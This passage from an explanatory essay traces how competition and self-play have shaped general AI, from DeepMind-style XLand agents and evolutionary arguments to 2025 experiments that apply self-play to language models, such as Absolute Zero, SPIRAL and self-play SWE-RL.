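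In one test the agent had to reach a purple pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading up to it, a situation it had never met in training. It threw objects about until a slab landed leaning against the upper floor, then used a gadget to freeze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the throwing may have been a habit for situations in which the agent didn't know what to do, but freezing the slab is less easily explained by luck.

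XLand also differs from hide-and-seek in what made the agents improve. In an experiment modelled on the third generation, removing the program that chose the tasks cut performance by about 65%, while removing the mechanism that let better agents replace worse ones cut it by only about 20%. In the early generations, an agent trained without the task-choosing program or a special reward for exploration learned nothing useful. Stooke and colleagues also trained the fourth generation for as long as the fifth, and it still fell behind, so more compute alone wasn't enough.

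Even the apparent arms races in XLand arose without rivals training against each other. Stooke and colleagues saved 13 versions of a fifth-generation agent and had every pair play hide-and-seek in 1,000 worlds. Hiding and seeking improved alternately, as they might in an arms race. But these versions had never trained together, and hide-and-seek was not among the training games, so the agents must have learned the relevant skills in other tasks. They trained against only a few opponents, but these had many different goals, so each could behave like many different rivals.

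Epoch AI estimates that XLand used about a fifth of AlphaStar's compute, yet it produced a much broader agent. The two projects are too different for an exact comparison, but the result suggests that varied tasks produced breadth with less compute than a larger contest at one game. That breadth is still limited. XLand has only a handful of shapes and colours and four basic relations (near, on, seeing and holding), so more training there would not teach an agent to read.

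A world that gives agents more to learn doesn't necessarily push them to learn it. Lu and colleagues designed JaxLife because they thought agents in earlier simulations had no way to discuss mathematics or build advanced machines. They programmed some of its robots by hand to show that the robots could patrol, carry agents and pass on messages. But in a short run, the agents that evolved mostly used the robots to help with their striped farmland, which later broke up.

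### Competition in nature

Competition in nature has run at a scale no laboratory can match. All living things share a common ancestor, so the ancestors of every bacterium, worm and oak have been competing for as long as ours have. Only one of the millions of living species has human-level intelligence. In most lineages, competition has favoured other traits, such as faster division, a thicker shell or seeds that travel further. Billions of years of competition therefore do not guarantee that a particular lineage will become intelligent.

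A defender of competition could reply that a biosphere with enough lineages will eventually produce an intelligent one. That may be true, but engineers using self-play would then have to run a great many separate lineages without knowing which would succeed. We also can't infer from our own existence how often a biosphere succeeds. Another reply is that the first intelligent species shuts out the others. This could explain why humans have no equals now, but not why hundreds of millions of years of competition between animals with brains produced nothing similar before us.

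Leibo and colleagues accept that autocurricula should affect other animals as strongly as they affect humans. They think humans differ because they keep what they discover, and they describe two ways in which this could reinforce itself. Growing populations compete for limited resources, which rewards new inventions. People copy the inventions that work, more people survive, and competition increases. A large population is also less likely to lose a craft because its only master has died.

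The other process begins with punishment. Small societies punish violent members and sometimes kill them, so over many generations people become less aggressive and more tolerant of strangers. This tolerance allows more communication and eventually language, which make it easier to agree on whom to punish. Neither process explains why it began in only one kind of ape, and Leibo and colleagues present both as possibilities.

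If they are right, self-play lacks an important way of learning, which is direct access to what others have worked out. A league of saved opponents preserves old strategies, but the learner only encounters them by playing against them. XLand's agents came closer, since each generation imitated the best agent of the last, but each still learned from a single predecessor rather than from the accumulated knowledge of many.

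### How the general systems of 2026 were built

The most general AI systems of 2026 are large language models, and contests between agents played little part in their early training. Developers first train a large network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it written by people. They then train the network on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program verifies, such as code that passes its tests. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple code before any reinforcement learning. Much of the models' breadth therefore comes from the text.

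Text is also the largest store of the cultural memory that Leibo and colleagues think made humans different. A language model learns from the results of thousands of years of human invention, whereas a self-play agent that starts from random weights has to rediscover everything its game rewards. Human competition and cooperation produced those results, so competition contributed indirectly to language models.

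The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy points out in his post *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that a newborn zebra can run soon after birth, which it couldn't have learned by trial and error in that time. Evolution supplied most of what it needed. Language models instead get their starting point by imitating human documents, and Karpathy calls this training a crude substitute for evolution. He doubts that AI could learn everything from scratch by reward, since animals, the usual inspiration for the idea, don't learn that way.

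Silver and Sutton would reply that a system can't get far beyond human knowledge by copying it. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* makes this argument and adds that high-quality human data is running out. It also argues that language models lost AlphaZero's ability to discover knowledge for itself. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Karpathy is mostly talking about where a learner should start, and Silver and Sutton about how it can go further.

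### Self-play that starts from a language model

Since 2025, several groups have combined the two approaches by applying self-play to models that had already learned from text.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model both set and solve small programming puzzles of three kinds. For a given program, the model predicts the output from an input or finds an input that would produce a given output. In the third kind, it writes a program from examples of inputs and outputs. Running the code shows whether an answer is right, so nobody has to mark it. The model earns the most for setting puzzles that it can solve only occasionally, and nothing for those it always or never solves. Like POET and XLand, the method looks for tasks at the edge of what the learner can do. Two versions of a model with seven billion weights improved at mathematics by an average of 10.9 and 15.2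 percentage points, although the training puzzles were all about code.

*SPIRAL* (2025), by Bo Liu, Leon Guertler and colleagues, is closer to the older game-playing runs. A model with four billion weights played against itself at tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. Liu and colleagues reported gains of 8% to 9% on tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The games involve almost no mathematics, and an expert can write out perfect play for Kuhn poker on one page, so the gains can't have come from anything deep in the games. More likely, the competition rewarded habits the model had already learned from text, such as checking cases one at a time and weighing up probabilities.

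Yuxiang Wei and colleagues applied self-play to software in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025). One model takes turns planting bugs in real software projects and repairing them, and automated tests decide whether a repair works. The model improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real programming problems. It also consistently scored higher than a version trained on problems that people had described in words. This is probably the richest environment of the three, because the projects contain years of people's work.

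These gains show that a learner can improve without a supply of human-written exercises, but they don't show what competition could do alone. "Zero" in the title of *Absolute Zero* refers to the data used during self-play, and the model had already learned from a vast amount of text and code. A network with random weights could hardly have begun any of the games in these experiments, since it would almost never produce a legal move in tic-tac-toe, let alone a working program. All three experiments also used just one learner, which played both sides, so none of them tested whether more rivals would help.
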